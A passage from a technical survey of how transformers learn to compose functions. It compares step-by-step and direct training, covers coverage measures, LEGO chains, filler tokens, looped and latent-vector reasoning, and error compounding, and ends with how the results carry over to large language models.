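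Detkov and Thomson argue that when the intermediate state is visible, a network can solve each step separately. It can memorize what action R does to every state it has seen without relating R to action L. When the state is hidden, the network has to apply R to a result of L that it computed internally, so learning how the two actions relate helps reduce the training loss.

This is consistent with the advantage of the step-by-step format on unseen chains. In those experiments, every lookup occurs in training and the model only has to combine them in a new order. Writing out the steps doesn't supply a lookup that is missing from training. The second training method also differs from the purely direct format. The network never receives the intermediate state as input, but it has to predict that state during training, much like the networks that Liu and colleagues trained to output the state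 after every symbol.

Direct training also helped in a simulated 3D environment, where networks predicted what a moving agent would see next. Hiding the intermediate views raised accuracy from 50 to 83 percent for movements that undo each other, and from 51 to 93 percent for movements whose order doesn't matter. In a similar test with family relations, pretrained language models scored about 1 percent when the training sentences named the intermediate person, and 73 percent on inferring grandparents from parents when the sentences left that person out.

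If repeating an action three, four or five times led back to the starting state, neither method helped the network infer missing transitions, even when the training sequences were long enough to contain the whole loop. Transitions that depended on other missing transitions were also harder to infer. In the world where the order of actions doesn't matter, a network trained on two actions at a time found 95 percent of the transitions that followed directly from the training data, 49 percent of those that required inferring another missing transition first, and 15 percent of those that required a further round of inference. Training on sequences of four actions raised the 49 percent figure to 95 percent.

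## Where step-by-step training fails

A step-by-step model can get a new chain wrong even if it has learned every lookup in it. At each step, it also has to find the right function, even if that function is in an unfamiliar place or the chain is longer than any in training. Outside training, it has to continue from its own earlier outputs, including any mistakes.

### Functions outside their usual positions

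Ramesh and colleagues tested step-by-step models on chains that allow any of the 21 functions at any position. Models failed on out-of-order chains when their training data contained none. Adding 100 out-of-order chains helped only partly, whereas training on ten in-order chains had been enough for models to handle nearly all the in-order ones.

The researchers grouped the test chains by displacement (the number of positions holding a function assigned to another position) and by the number of real functions, then averaged accuracy over up to 1,000 chains for each combination. Accuracy fell as either number grew.

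Highly displaced chains are also the most common. At each position, 5 of the 21 functions are in order (the position's own four and the identity) and the other 16 are displaced. The number of chains with displacement d is therefore C(5, d) × 16ᵈ × 5⁵⁻ᵈ, where C(5, d) is the number of ways to choose the d positions:

| Displacement | Chains | Share of all chains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,125 | 0.1% |
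| 1 | 50,000 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 320,000 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 1,024,000 | 25.1% |
| 4 | 1,638,400 | 40.1% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 25.7% |

A model that handles every in-order chain but no others handles less than a thousandth of all chains. About 91 percent of all chains have at least three displaced functions.

The network constructed in Theorem C.1 would get all of these chains right, because it finds each function by its position and has the same lookups available at every step. The trained networks must work differently, and may choose each function by its group instead of its position in the chain. On the out-of-order chain F2 F1, such a network would apply F1 first, turning "a c b" into "b a c" and then "a b c". The correct outputs are "b c a" and then "c a b". Ramesh and colleagues report the models' accuracy but not their wrong answers, so this explanation remains untested.

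Models have difficulty with flexible order when training ties each function to one position. They did generalize in the variant where the same four functions could fill any position.

It is less clear why 100 out-of-order chains don't fix this. If they were an even sample of the four million, each function would appear at each position in about five of them, so almost no combination of function and position would be missing. But about 40 percent of the 441 possible pairs of neighboring functions would be missing. Perhaps the models need training examples of those pairs, or perhaps a handful of examples is too few to undo the link between function and position.

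### Measuring module coverage

Pruthi and colleagues treat position and neighbors as two parts of module coverage, which is how well training shows each function in the places it has in the test. They measure both with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over all x

It is zero if P and Q are the same, and infinite if P includes something that never occurs under Q. For chains of k functions, the position-wise and pair-wise divergences are:

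D_pos = (1/k) Σ D_KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ)), summed over positions j

D_pair = D_KL(P_test(T, T′) ‖ P_train(T, T′))

Here Tⱼ is the function at position j, and (T, T′) is any pair of neighboring functions, wherever in the chain it occurs.

Suppose training consists of F1 F2, F1 F3, F2 F1 and F3 F2 in equal parts, and the test consists of F2 F3 and F3 F1. At the first position, F2 and F3 each make up a quarter of the training data but half of the test. The divergence there is

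½ ln(0.50 / 0.25) + ½ ln(0.50 / 0.25) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The second position gives the same value, so D_pos is also 0.69.

The two measures can give opposite results. If the training set is F1 F2 F3, F2 F3 F1 and F3 F1 F2, and the test set is F1 F3 F2, F2 F1 F3 and F3 F2 F1, every function appears equally often at every position in both sets, so D_pos is zero. But the sets share no ordered pair of neighboring functions, so D_pair is infinite.

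Step-by-step models can succeed even when D_pair is infinite. In chains of two functions, every unseen chain is also an unseen pair, and Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models were still near-perfect on unseen pairs of bijections. However, training included 24 of the 30 pairs, so each function had already appeared next to most of the others.

The researchers varied position coverage gradually by making three of the six functions more likely at each position in training and the other three more likely in the test. The favored group shifted by one function from each position to the next, so every function was common at some position in the training chains. At the strongest setting, a favored function had 220 times the sampling weight of an unfavored one.

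Accuracy fell steadily as D_pos grew, and it fell faster for the string functions than for the bijections. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to composition equivalence, which can encourage shortcuts even in step-by-step models. Some of these models reached correct answers after wrong steps.

Stronger bias also left fewer distinct chains in the sample, 50 instead of 360 at the strongest setting, which could have lowered accuracy on its own. The researchers therefore trained other models on equally few chains without any bias. Having fewer chains explained only part of the drop for the string functions. For the bijections it made hardly any difference, so the change in positions was the main cause.

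The way a network represents position also matters. With absolute position codes, the network adds a learned vector for position t to the vector of the token there:

zₜ = E(xₜ) + P(t)

Relative position codes add to the attention scores a learned term that depends on the distance between two positions. Step-by-step models with absolute codes were more sensitive to position shifts, especially on bijections, and needed more training chains to generalize.

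A likely reason is that the vector for F1 at position 2 is E(F1) + P(2), a sum that never occurs in training if F1 is always first. With relative codes, F1 starts out as the same vector at every position, and the letter to fetch is always the same distance back. But the distance to the right task token still changes from step to step, so relative codes don't entirely remove the dependence on position.

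Changing which functions are neighbors had much less effect on bijections. Accuracy held up until the most extreme settings, where test pairs never appeared in training. The string functions were again more sensitive.

Coverage affects direct models too, even when equivalent chains in training should help them. In the earlier experiment with six bijections and one identity, direct models with absolute codes stopped improving once about half of the test chains had an equivalent in training. Most of their remaining errors were on chains that began with the identity.

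### More or fewer functions than in training

Pruthi and colleagues also trained models on chains with a fixed number of real functions and tested them on chains with more or fewer, padding all chains to seven positions. Step-by-step models did well only when the number was close to the one in training. Direct models failed completely on bijections whenever the number changed.

Changing the number of functions also changes coverage, because it changes how often the identity appears. If the identities are placed at random, training chains with six real functions have the identity at one position in seven. The divergence D_pos is only 0.07 for test chains with five real functions, but it rises to 0.50 for three and 0.84 for two, where five of the seven positions hold the identity. Pruthi and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, with the divergence growing as the number of functions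 moved away from the number used in training.

Because of the padding, a step-by-step model always writes seven strings, so these results don't show how it would handle longer sequences. Longer sequences would pose an additional problem for models with absolute position codes, because they would include positions whose vectors received no training.

### Longer chains in LEGO

The LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations) task is better suited to testing length. *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a simple model of following a chain of reasoning. A prompt lists clauses in any order, such as "c = −b; a = +1; b = −a", and the network has to find the value of every variable. Here a is 1, b is −1 and c is 1.

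Huang and colleagues' proof about one-layer transformers covers a version of LEGO in which the network writes out the values one at a time and finds each clause by its variable name. When the researchers shuffled the clauses, the network still attended to the right ones. Task tokens have no variable names, so success on longer LEGO chains doesn't imply success on longer chains of task tokens.

In this setting, the feed-forward layer does the same lookup at every length, but attention has more irrelevant clauses to ignore. Each of them keeps a small share of the attention, and these shares add up. If ε is the misdirected share after training on chains of two, then for chains of length L it is at most about

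L / (L + 1/ε)

ignoring constant factors. If ε is 1 percent, the limit is 9 percent for ten steps and 50 percent for a hundred. If ε is 0.01 percent, it is still only 1 percent at a hundred steps.

How small ε becomes during training depends on the functions. In a simply transitive group, exactly one function leads from any value to any other, as when the functions add 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 modulo 6. Huang and colleagues prove that for such groups, ε shrinks as a power of the vocabulary size d. Training on chains of one and two functions is then enough to solve chains of up to about dᶜ functions, for some constant c between 0 and 1. When the functions are all the permutations of the values, Huang and colleagues prove only that ε falls to a small constant, which is enough to double the chain length.

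In experiments, a one-layer network trained on chains of five additions modulo 6 remained almost perfectly accurate on chains of up to 160. When the functions were instead all 120 permutations of five values, accuracy stayed high only on chains up to a few times longer than those in training. In tests with 10 and 20 functions, attention to the correct function clause weakened toward the end of the chain for the permutations but stayed fairly even for the additions.

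Huang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to distractors, which are other clauses whose function happens to produce the right next value. But distractors should be about equally common in both experiments. The functions are random and can repeat, so any other clause is a distractor with probability 1/6 for the additions, where only the same function produces the right value, and 1/5 for the permutations, where 24 of the 120 do. Another cause suggested by the proof may matter more. With all permutations, the feed-forward units come to respond much more strongly to the correct function than to the current value, which makes it harder to balance attention between the clause that supplies the function and the one that supplies the value.

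Further training can overcome the limit for permutations. Huang and colleagues used a network trained on chains of five to generate answers for chains of ten, retrained it on those answers, and repeated the process for chains of 20 and 40. The final network was nearly perfect on chains of up to 160, although the researchers supplied no correct answers for chains longer than five. This works because a network that can already handle twice its training length generates almost entirely correct training data for the next round.

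### Shortcuts in LEGO

Other LEGO experiments show that training on the intermediate values isn't enough if the network can't read them back. These experiments use BERT, a transformer that reads the whole prompt at once, and ALBERT, a version whose layers all share the same weights. Both are trained on the intermediate values, as in the step-by-step format, but they output the values of all variables in a single forward pass, so they never receive their own answers as input.

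Zhang and colleagues gave the networks prompts with 12 variables but trained them only on the values of the first six in the chain. ALBERT was near-perfect on the next two variables, while BERT was only slightly better than chance on the next one. When trained on all 12 values, both networks learned the last variable before almost all the others. They had probably found a shortcut, because the last variable is easy to identify by its name, which appears only once, and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even. To test the effect of this shortcut, the researchers trained the networks on the first five variables and the last one. The networks then did much worse on the variables in between.

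Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, found the same difference between the two architectures on shorter chains. They trained the networks on four variables at a time, with two operations, the identity and one reflection of a triangle. BERT learned the four variables but was at chance on a fifth and sixth, while ALBERT generalized. In ALBERT, each clause attended mainly to the one before it in the chain, as expected from a network that repeats the same step. In BERT's later layers, all the clauses attended to a single token in the first one. Redman and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a shortcut, though they didn't intervene on the attention to confirm it.

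They also trained networks on several small sets of operations, one set after another, then tested them on chains that mixed the sets. A small ALBERT network got about 35 percent of the fifth variables right, little better than chance. This is another failure of coverage, since operations from different sets had never appeared in the same chain during training. Accuracy rose to nearly 60 percent when they kept some earlier examples in the training data, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on mixed chains throughout. Gradually adding chains that combined old and new operations closed this gap for ALBERT but not for BERT, which seems to have kept its original shortcut.

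### How errors build up

During training, a network always continues from correct earlier tokens, because the training text contains them. Some tests also supply the correct intermediate outputs, whatever the model would have written, a method called guided generation or teacher forcing. In free generation, the model continues from its own outputs.

Suppose a model applies F1 to "a c b" and writes "b a a" instead of "b a c". In guided generation it would still continue from "b a c", but in free generation it applies F2 to "b a a" and gets "a b b" instead of "a b c". The second step is right, but it starts from the wrong string. Since a bijection never gives two letters the same output, only another mistake can repair a wrong letter in a later step. Some other string functions can remove an error, for example by dropping the wrong letter.

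This may be why the models that Ramesh and colleagues trained only on chains with two real functions did well in guided generation but not in free generation. A model that gets 90 percent of letters right at each step would get only 59 percent of the final letters right after five steps.

If every step has the same probability p of being correct, independently of the others, the probability of getting all L steps right is pᴸ:

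| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

Here a step means a whole string. If the 99 percent applied to each letter and strings had six letters, the probability would fall to 74 percent for five steps and 5 percent for 50. A model needs a per-step accuracy of about 99.994 percent to get 99 percent of 160-step chains entirely right, as the best LEGO networks roughly do.

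Real errors are rarely independent. A model that always picks the most likely token makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same prompt, and its mistakes may be concentrated in a few functions or in chains with poor coverage. If accuracy averages 99 percent per step, the share of 50-step chains without any error could be from 50 to 99 percent. It is 50 percent if no chain contains more than one error, and 99 percent if all the errors fall in the same 1 percent of chains.

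Accuracy per step can also change along the chain. In the permutation version of LEGO, attention to the right clause weakens at later steps, so extrapolating from short chains would overestimate accuracy on long ones. An early mistake can make later ones more likely if it produces text unlike anything in training. This matters less with bijections, because every string of letters is a possible intermediate output and the next lookup works the same way on a wrong letter as on a right one.

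## Written steps as working memory

A common explanation for the success of the step-by-step format is that the written steps act as a working memory. The model stores its current state as tokens in its context (the text it can attend to), reads them back in later passes, and therefore has to compute only one function at a time. If yₜ is the string after t functions, each step has the form:

yₜ = Fₜ(yₜ₋₁)

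Step t needs only the name of the function Fₜ and the string yₜ₋₁, which are both in the context. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes written reasoning in general as the state of a computation rather than a log of it. A state has to contain only what the computation needs to continue, and different computations can lead to the same state. In the running example, F2 needs only the string "b a c", regardless of how that string was produced.

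The working-memory explanation could be wrong if the step-by-step format works for some reason other than storage, or if a trained model writes its steps without using them.

### Three changes at once

With five functions and six letters, a step-by-step model uses more computation because it generates its output in 30 forward passes instead of six. Each result is written into the text, where later passes can attend to it. The training text also provides a label for each of the 30 letters, and each label shows the effect of a single function. A direct model gets labels only for the six letters of the final result.

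Comparing the two formats can't show which of these changes matters. Ramesh and colleagues emphasize the additional forward passes. Pruthi and colleagues found that step-by-step models need less training data, and attribute this to the additional information in the intermediate outputs. Several other designs change only some of the three:

| Design | More serial steps | Where intermediate results can go | Labels for intermediate results |
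|---|---|---|---|
| Direct format | No | Vectors inside one pass | No |
| Filler tokens (meaningless symbols before the answer) | No | Vectors at the extra positions | Not normally |
| Looped network (the same layers run several times) | Yes | Vectors passed to the next loop | Depends on the training |
| Hidden-vector reasoning (a vector fed back in place of a token) | Yes | Vectors fed back as input | Often indirect |
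| Step-by-step format | Yes | Tokens | Yes |

### Filler tokens

If written steps helped only by giving a model more tokens to process, a row of dots should help too. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early test that replaced a language model's written reasoning with "..." tokens. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) report in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that such tokens didn't help the commercial models of the time. They then looked for a task on which the tokens should help.

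In their main task, 3SUM, the network gets a list of numbers and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. A network can solve this by adding every pair and checking whether the list contains the third number needed. No sum depends on another, so the network can compute one at each dot, all in the same layer, and look for matches in a later layer.

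On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a four-layer network with 34 million weights reached 100 percent accuracy with dots. Without dots, it reached 66 percent, close to guessing on this task, despite training five times as long. On an easier task with pairs of numbers, the best accuracy was 95.1 percent with written steps, 93.6 percent with dots and 78.7 percent with neither.

The dots also provided storage. Pfau and colleagues took a network trained on lists of 14 numbers, froze everything except the last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy was 98 percent with 60 percent of the dots and fell as they removed more. The vectors at the dots evidently contained results that the network needed for its answer, so filler tokens don't isolate computation from storage, even though the visible tokens have no content.

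The networks needed written steps in training to learn to use the dots. In the successful runs, half of the training sequences contained dots and the other half contained the pairwise sums written out. Networks trained on dots alone stayed at about 71 percent, no better than networks without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried written steps that depended on earlier results, but in eight of nine runs these didn't teach the network to use the dots.

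Function composition has this kind of dependence, because F2 needs the result of F1. When the model writes dots instead of that result, the result can't return to the bottom layer as input, because the next token after a dot is another dot, whatever the network has just computed. The result can only move up, for example from the fourth layer at one dot to the fifth layer at the next. *Think before you speak* (2023), which trained language models with pause tokens, also points out that the network processes such tokens in parallel, so they add no serial computation.

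Larger models can sometimes use filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that dots, numbers or letters improved the answers of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions with a known intermediate value. These tokens helped only when placed between the question and the answer. With causal attention, a token placed before the question cannot attend to it.

### Looped networks and matched labels

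In their study of finite-state automata, Zhang and colleagues compared written steps with several alternatives, using the same labels for all of them. The task was the same state tracking as before, on A₅ and two other groups with 60 elements. All networks had the same width and number of layers. The looped and recurrent transformers had to output the state after every update, as the transformer with written steps did.

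The transformer with written steps learned sequences with 100 times as many updates as it had layers. Transformers with pause tokens, loops or other recurrence handled longer sequences than an ordinary transformer, but also failed beyond some length. Labels alone therefore can't explain why written steps work better on long sequences. The result for looped networks is harder to interpret, because the amount of serial computation they can do depends on how many loops they run.

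LSTMs, which store their state without writing tokens, also learned all three groups when the test sequences resembled those in training. Like a transformer with written steps, an LSTM takes more serial steps on longer sequences and can start each step from the latest state.

Looped transformers can also learn without written steps. Kohli and colleagues trained a looped network on two-step questions with only final answers, and it learned to combine facts that it had never seen combined in training. The network also trained on every fact individually, which amounts to a label for each single step. In other experiments, their looped networks answered questions with more steps than any in training if they ran for more loops. Too many loops made the predictions worse again, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) likewise found that a looped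 transformer could go beyond its training range on a graph connectivity task, while fixed-depth networks barely could.

### Hidden vectors in place of tokens

When a model writes a step, it chooses one token and continues from that token's vector. Hidden-vector reasoning leaves out the choice and feeds a vector from the network back in as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general form:

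hₜ = F(x, e₁ … eₜ), eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here F is the transformer, x is the prompt, and hₜ is the vector at the last position after all the layers. The function g turns hₜ into the next input or passes it on unchanged. The Coconut method replaces written steps with such vectors in stages during training. Another method, CODI, trains one network both as a teacher that writes out its steps and as a student that uses hidden vectors. Training moves the student's internal vectors just before the answer closer to the teacher's.

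Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested a three-layer CODI network with six hidden-vector steps on a task much like function composition:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

Each input xₜ acts as a function on the state. When the network had to compute two steps, the intermediate state was readable from its hidden vectors. Blocking the answer position from attending to those vectors and the markers around them reduced accuracy to 3.8 percent. Both intermediate states were readable with three steps, but only the last one or two were with four or more, although six vectors are more than enough for the three intermediate states of a four-step chain.

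Liang and Pan explain this by how much information each function destroys. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information from earlier inputs is lost. Thirty of the 50 possible multipliers lose some information this way, so the network can often get the answer from the last few inputs. If the modulus is prime, multiplying by anything except zero is one-to-one, so every earlier input can still affect the answer. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped and the intermediate states largely disappeared from the hidden vectors. Liang and Pan found the same change in a function composition task when they varied the share of one-to-one functions.

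Bijections are therefore hard for this kind of network. That is odd if the hidden vectors store the current state, because the state is a single number whether or not the functions are one-to-one. A network that updated it at every step would have no more to remember with a prime modulus. The drop suggests that these networks were not updating the state in this way. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about Coconut, whose vectors seem to act mostly as placeholders.

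The problem may be the labels, since CODI compares teacher and student at only one point, just before the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained vectors to encode specific intermediate numbers. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model, on long multiplication and on finding the highest-sum path through a grid of numbers. The vectors worked almost as well as written digits on multiplication, but accuracy was 9 percent lower on one size of grid.

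Zhu and colleagues also tested how much computation a model can do between two stored results. They merged neighboring vectors in the grid task, so that each stored value was up to three operations from the next instead of one. Classifiers trained on the model's layers could recover values of one or two digits almost as well as before, but almost none of the larger values. This fits the working-memory account well, since the model needed to store its results often enough to keep each step small.

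Supervising a model's hidden steps doesn't always work as well as having it write the steps out. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), supervising the hidden steps made training easier, but the model still did worse than one with written steps. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), however, networks with supervised recurrent states generalized to longer sequences better than networks with written steps, both on parity and on tracking the values of variables.

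### Labels for each step inside the network

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most informative comparison in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. They trained networks to find the value of every variable in a list of equations such as x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2 and x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂, with arithmetic modulo 23. The training problems had up to 32 variables and the test problems had up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every value was right.

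| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, no written steps | Fails on all but small problems |
| Recurrent transformer, labels only at the end | Slightly better, but also fails |
| Transformer with written steps | Near-perfect up to 32 variables, some success up to about 40 |
| Recurrent transformer, labels at every iteration | Better than written steps, declines slowly on larger problems |
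| The same, with discrete states | Clearly better again |
| The same, trained to correct errors | Near-perfect in all tests |

The networks that failed also had labels for the intermediate values, because the required answer includes every variable, but those labels came only at the end of the computation. In the successful recurrent networks, the loss after iteration t covered all the variables that t rounds of calculation can reach, so the labels specified what to compute and by when, as written steps do. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of step labels, because the successful recurrent networks could also run more iterations on deeper problems, while the recurrent network without step labels couldn't.

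The discrete states work much like written tokens. After each iteration, the network picks the most likely value for each variable and starts the next iteration from the standard vector for that value. Altabaa and colleagues think that small inaccuracies in the vectors would otherwise build up across iterations. Similarly, a written b is the same token however uncertain the model was when it chose it. But this also makes a wrong choice as definite as a right one. To counter this, Altabaa and colleagues corrupted some stored values during training, and the network learned to repair them in the next iteration.

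For chains of two bijections, the step-by-step format probably succeeds mainly because it provides labels for the intermediate letters. A 12-layer direct model already has enough layers to do two lookups in a single pass. Liu and colleagues also found that transformers trained with labels for the state after every symbol could compose a hundred functions in a single pass. One could test this explanation by adding a training loss for the intermediate letters at a middle layer of a direct model, which neither Ramesh and colleagues nor Pruthi and colleagues tried. For much longer chains, a network of fixed depth also needs more serial steps.

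### Theorems about written steps

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that written steps extend this range. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the results, a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough to solve problems as hard as any in NC¹, such as composing permutations of five objects. With polynomially many steps, a two-layer transformer can compute anything that a circuit of polynomial size can.

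The second result comes from having the transformer write out the value of one gate of the circuit per step. Attention fetches the gate's inputs from the earlier tokens, and the feed-forward layer combines them. Only the number of gates then matters, not the depth of the circuit. The one-layer construction of Ramesh and colleagues is a simple case, with a table lookup in place of each gate and one token for each function in the chain.

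Filler tokens, such as repeated dots, don't have this effect. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer reading n tokens is equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth whose size is polynomial in n. Adding polynomially many dots keeps the circuit's size polynomial in the original input length, so the circuit stays in TC⁰. Dots can still help with problems inside that class. For example, a network can check whether any combination of k inputs has some property by using about nᵏ dots, one for each combination.

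These theorems concern what a network can compute with the right weights. They don't show that training finds those weights, and direct models fail on two bijections even though suitable weights exist. The suspected gap between TC⁰ and NC¹ also appears only as inputs keep getting longer.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between what is possible and what networks learn. One of their three groups combines the even permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5. Tracking it is in TC⁰, so circuit complexity gives no reason to expect a fixed-depth transformer to fail. The transformers without written steps still couldn't learn it for long sequences. Huang and colleagues' proof about gradient descent covers learning with written steps, but only for a one-layer network and a simplified training procedure.

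### Changing a written step

If a model reads its stored state, changing that state should change what follows in a predictable way. Suppose the model applies F1 to "a c b" and writes "b a c", which an experimenter then replaces with "c a c". F2 swaps a and b, so a model that reads the text should continue with "c b c". A model that computes the answer from the original input should still write "a b c". Both methods fit the training data perfectly, because the steps in the training text are always correct.

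Neither Ramesh and colleagues nor Pruthi and colleagues ran this test on their bijection models, although the attention maps described earlier suggest that the one-layer network reads the previous string. Zhang and colleagues gave their A₅ networks false states and accuracy dropped, but the drop doesn't show whether the networks applied the next update to the false states.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model's answers depend on its written steps, using multiplication and the grid task. They changed one number in the steps, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They then checked whether the answer matched the result of calculating correctly from the changed number. In one example, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the multiplication 8,493 × 7. The model then wrote 59,471, as the false carry implies, instead of the correct 59,451.

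The model often responded in this way, more reliably on the grid task than on multiplication. Its most common failure on multiplication was taking a shortcut. When the model was multiplying 7,967 by 1,000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next written digit changed accordingly, but the model still copied 7,967 into the result, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. It didn't use the digits and carries it had written out. The same model can therefore depend on its written steps in one place and ignore them in another where there is an easier way to the result.

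### Right answers after wrong steps

Pruthi and colleagues looked for such shortcuts without changing any text. They compared how often a step-by-step model got the final output right with how often it got both the final output and every intermediate string right. With the string functions, where many chains are equivalent, the final output was right more often, so some correct answers must have come after wrong steps. With random bijections, the two accuracies matched exactly.

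They conclude that equivalences encourage shortcuts, because they give the model several ways to reach the same answer. But a model can also get a right answer after a wrong step even if it relies on its written steps, as long as the next function discards the error. Suppose the correct intermediate string is "t r a i n" and the model writes "t r a i l". The filter function keeps only the vowels, so it returns "a i" either way. Identifying a shortcut would require checking whether each string follows from the one the model wrote before it.

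A bijection can't map a wrong input to the right output, so the matching accuracies are what one would expect if the models read their own steps. The match would mean little if the models rarely made mistakes, but it also held when the researchers took models trained on chains of six functions and tested them on shorter chains, where step-by-step models often failed. This evidence is still indirect because a model that applied the wrong function, for example, could get both the step and a separately computed answer wrong.

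### The comparison with human memory

Human working memory is a small store that keeps information available while a person uses it, such as a carry in mental arithmetic. Written steps similarly hold partial results for the current task, while the functions are stored in the network's weights, much as a person keeps the multiplication table in long-term memory. Written steps also let the network do a long calculation in small steps.

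A person can keep only a few items in working memory and soon loses them, whereas every token stays unchanged in the model's context as long as there is room. After the model has written "a b c", the earlier strings "b a c" and "a c b" are still there. Written steps are therefore more like notes on paper. The model's difficulty is finding the right string among many, as in the long LEGO chains where attention spreads to irrelevant clauses.

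Comparing written steps to notes on paper is also imperfect, because the visible tokens may not be the whole memory. In a network with more than one layer, attention reads the hidden vectors at earlier positions, and these can contain results that the model never wrote down. The dots in 3SUM are an extreme case, since the dots themselves record no results.

*State over Tokens* warns against reading a model's steps as an explanation of its reasoning, as a reader usually can with a person's notes. The text looks like a continuous account, but the model uses it as a series of separate states, and most of the computation behind each token does not appear in the text. This hardly matters with bijections, because each step is a single lookup whose input and output are both visible.

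## How far the results carry over to language models

Most of the networks discussed so far are small and learn from text that the experimenters generated. A language model learns from an enormous and mostly undisclosed collection of web pages, books and code, in which each operation appears in many settings. Addition, for example, appears on its own and inside longer calculations, sometimes with the intermediate results and sometimes with only the answer.

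Ramesh and colleagues trained a separate network on each format, and their direct models never saw an intermediate output. Language models train on a mixture of the two formats, so even when one answers without writing any steps, it uses weights that also learned from worked solutions. Its answers therefore don't test the claim that training on final outputs alone rarely teaches a model the separate functions.

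Large language models have many more layers than the 12 in most of these experiments, so they can perform more successive operations in one forward pass. After learning to imitate text, they usually go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer. In that case, the model can still write out intermediate results, as in the step-by-step format, but it gets no labels for them.

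### Joining fragments from different texts

*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) still uses invented functions but scatters them through the training text, much as related facts appear in different places on the web. Each function adds or subtracts a constant. Suppose B is always A + 1 and C is always B + 2. One training sequence might contain "A=100, Z=3, B=101, H=1", where Z and H are random noise, and another might contain B and C, but no sequence contains the whole chain. In the test, the network gets a value for A and has to write out B and C, so this is a version of the step-by-step format.

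Three-layer networks failed when the prompt contained only the starting value. They computed the correct number for a given letter but almost never wrote the right letters in the right order. Accuracy rose sharply when the prompt began with a worked example of the same chain with other numbers. After training on fragments of up to three letters, the networks got at best 99.6 percent of five-letter chains entirely correct. The fragments had to be at least about 30 percent as long as the full chain. GPT-2 models with up to 36 layers showed the same pattern.

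The worked example serves the same purpose as the task tokens, because it gives the order of the complete chain and the network fills in the values. This is close to an unseen composition, but it doesn't show that a network can infer, without being given the order, that the path from A to C goes through B.

Yin and Wang attribute the copying of the order to induction heads, which are a pair of attention heads in different layers. A one-layer network with one head got only 2.2 percent of the chains right, although its numbers were still correct. But a one-layer network with two heads got 77.6 percent right, so there must be another way to copy at least some of the order.

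### Larger problems

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of the two formats in a large pretrained model. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a task of picking numbers from a list, once with answers only and once with the calculation written out. The answer-only training set for multiplication had about 1.8 million examples. Both versions were nearly perfect on problems of the sizes they had trained on but failed on larger ones. For multiplication, the researchers also continued training for 60 epochs on answers and 40 on written steps, at a total cost of $90,000, but performance on larger problems did not improve.

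They concluded that GPT-3 was matching pieces of calculations from its training data. They thought producing text one token at a time was a fundamental obstacle that written steps couldn't remove.

The tie between the formats doesn't necessarily contradict the results on bijections, because the two tests differ. An unseen chain of bijections is usually as long as the chains in training, while a larger multiplication problem needs a longer calculation. Step-by-step models also did badly when the number of functions differed from that in training. Length isn't a fundamental obstacle, though, at least for simple steps, since the small networks of Huang and colleagues later progressed from solving chains of five to solving chains of 160.

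By 2026, many models had been trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested 15 open models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights, on arithmetic procedures spelled out in the prompt. A procedure starts from two numbers, S1 and S2, and continues with lines such as "S3 = S1 + S2" and "S4 = S3 − S2". The models only have to carry out the steps, not discover or remember any rule. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on procedures with five steps to 20 percent on those with 95.

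These averages don't follow the simple formula for compounding errors, which assumes that every step is equally reliable. By that formula, if 63 percent of five-step procedures come out right, almost none of the 95-step ones should. One reason for the mismatch is that the averages combine strong models with others that failed at every length.

Part of the decline also comes from the arithmetic. Repeated multiplication produced numbers above 10¹⁹⁰, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference value after rounding to three decimal places, so a model could follow every step in order and still be marked wrong because of one digit. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

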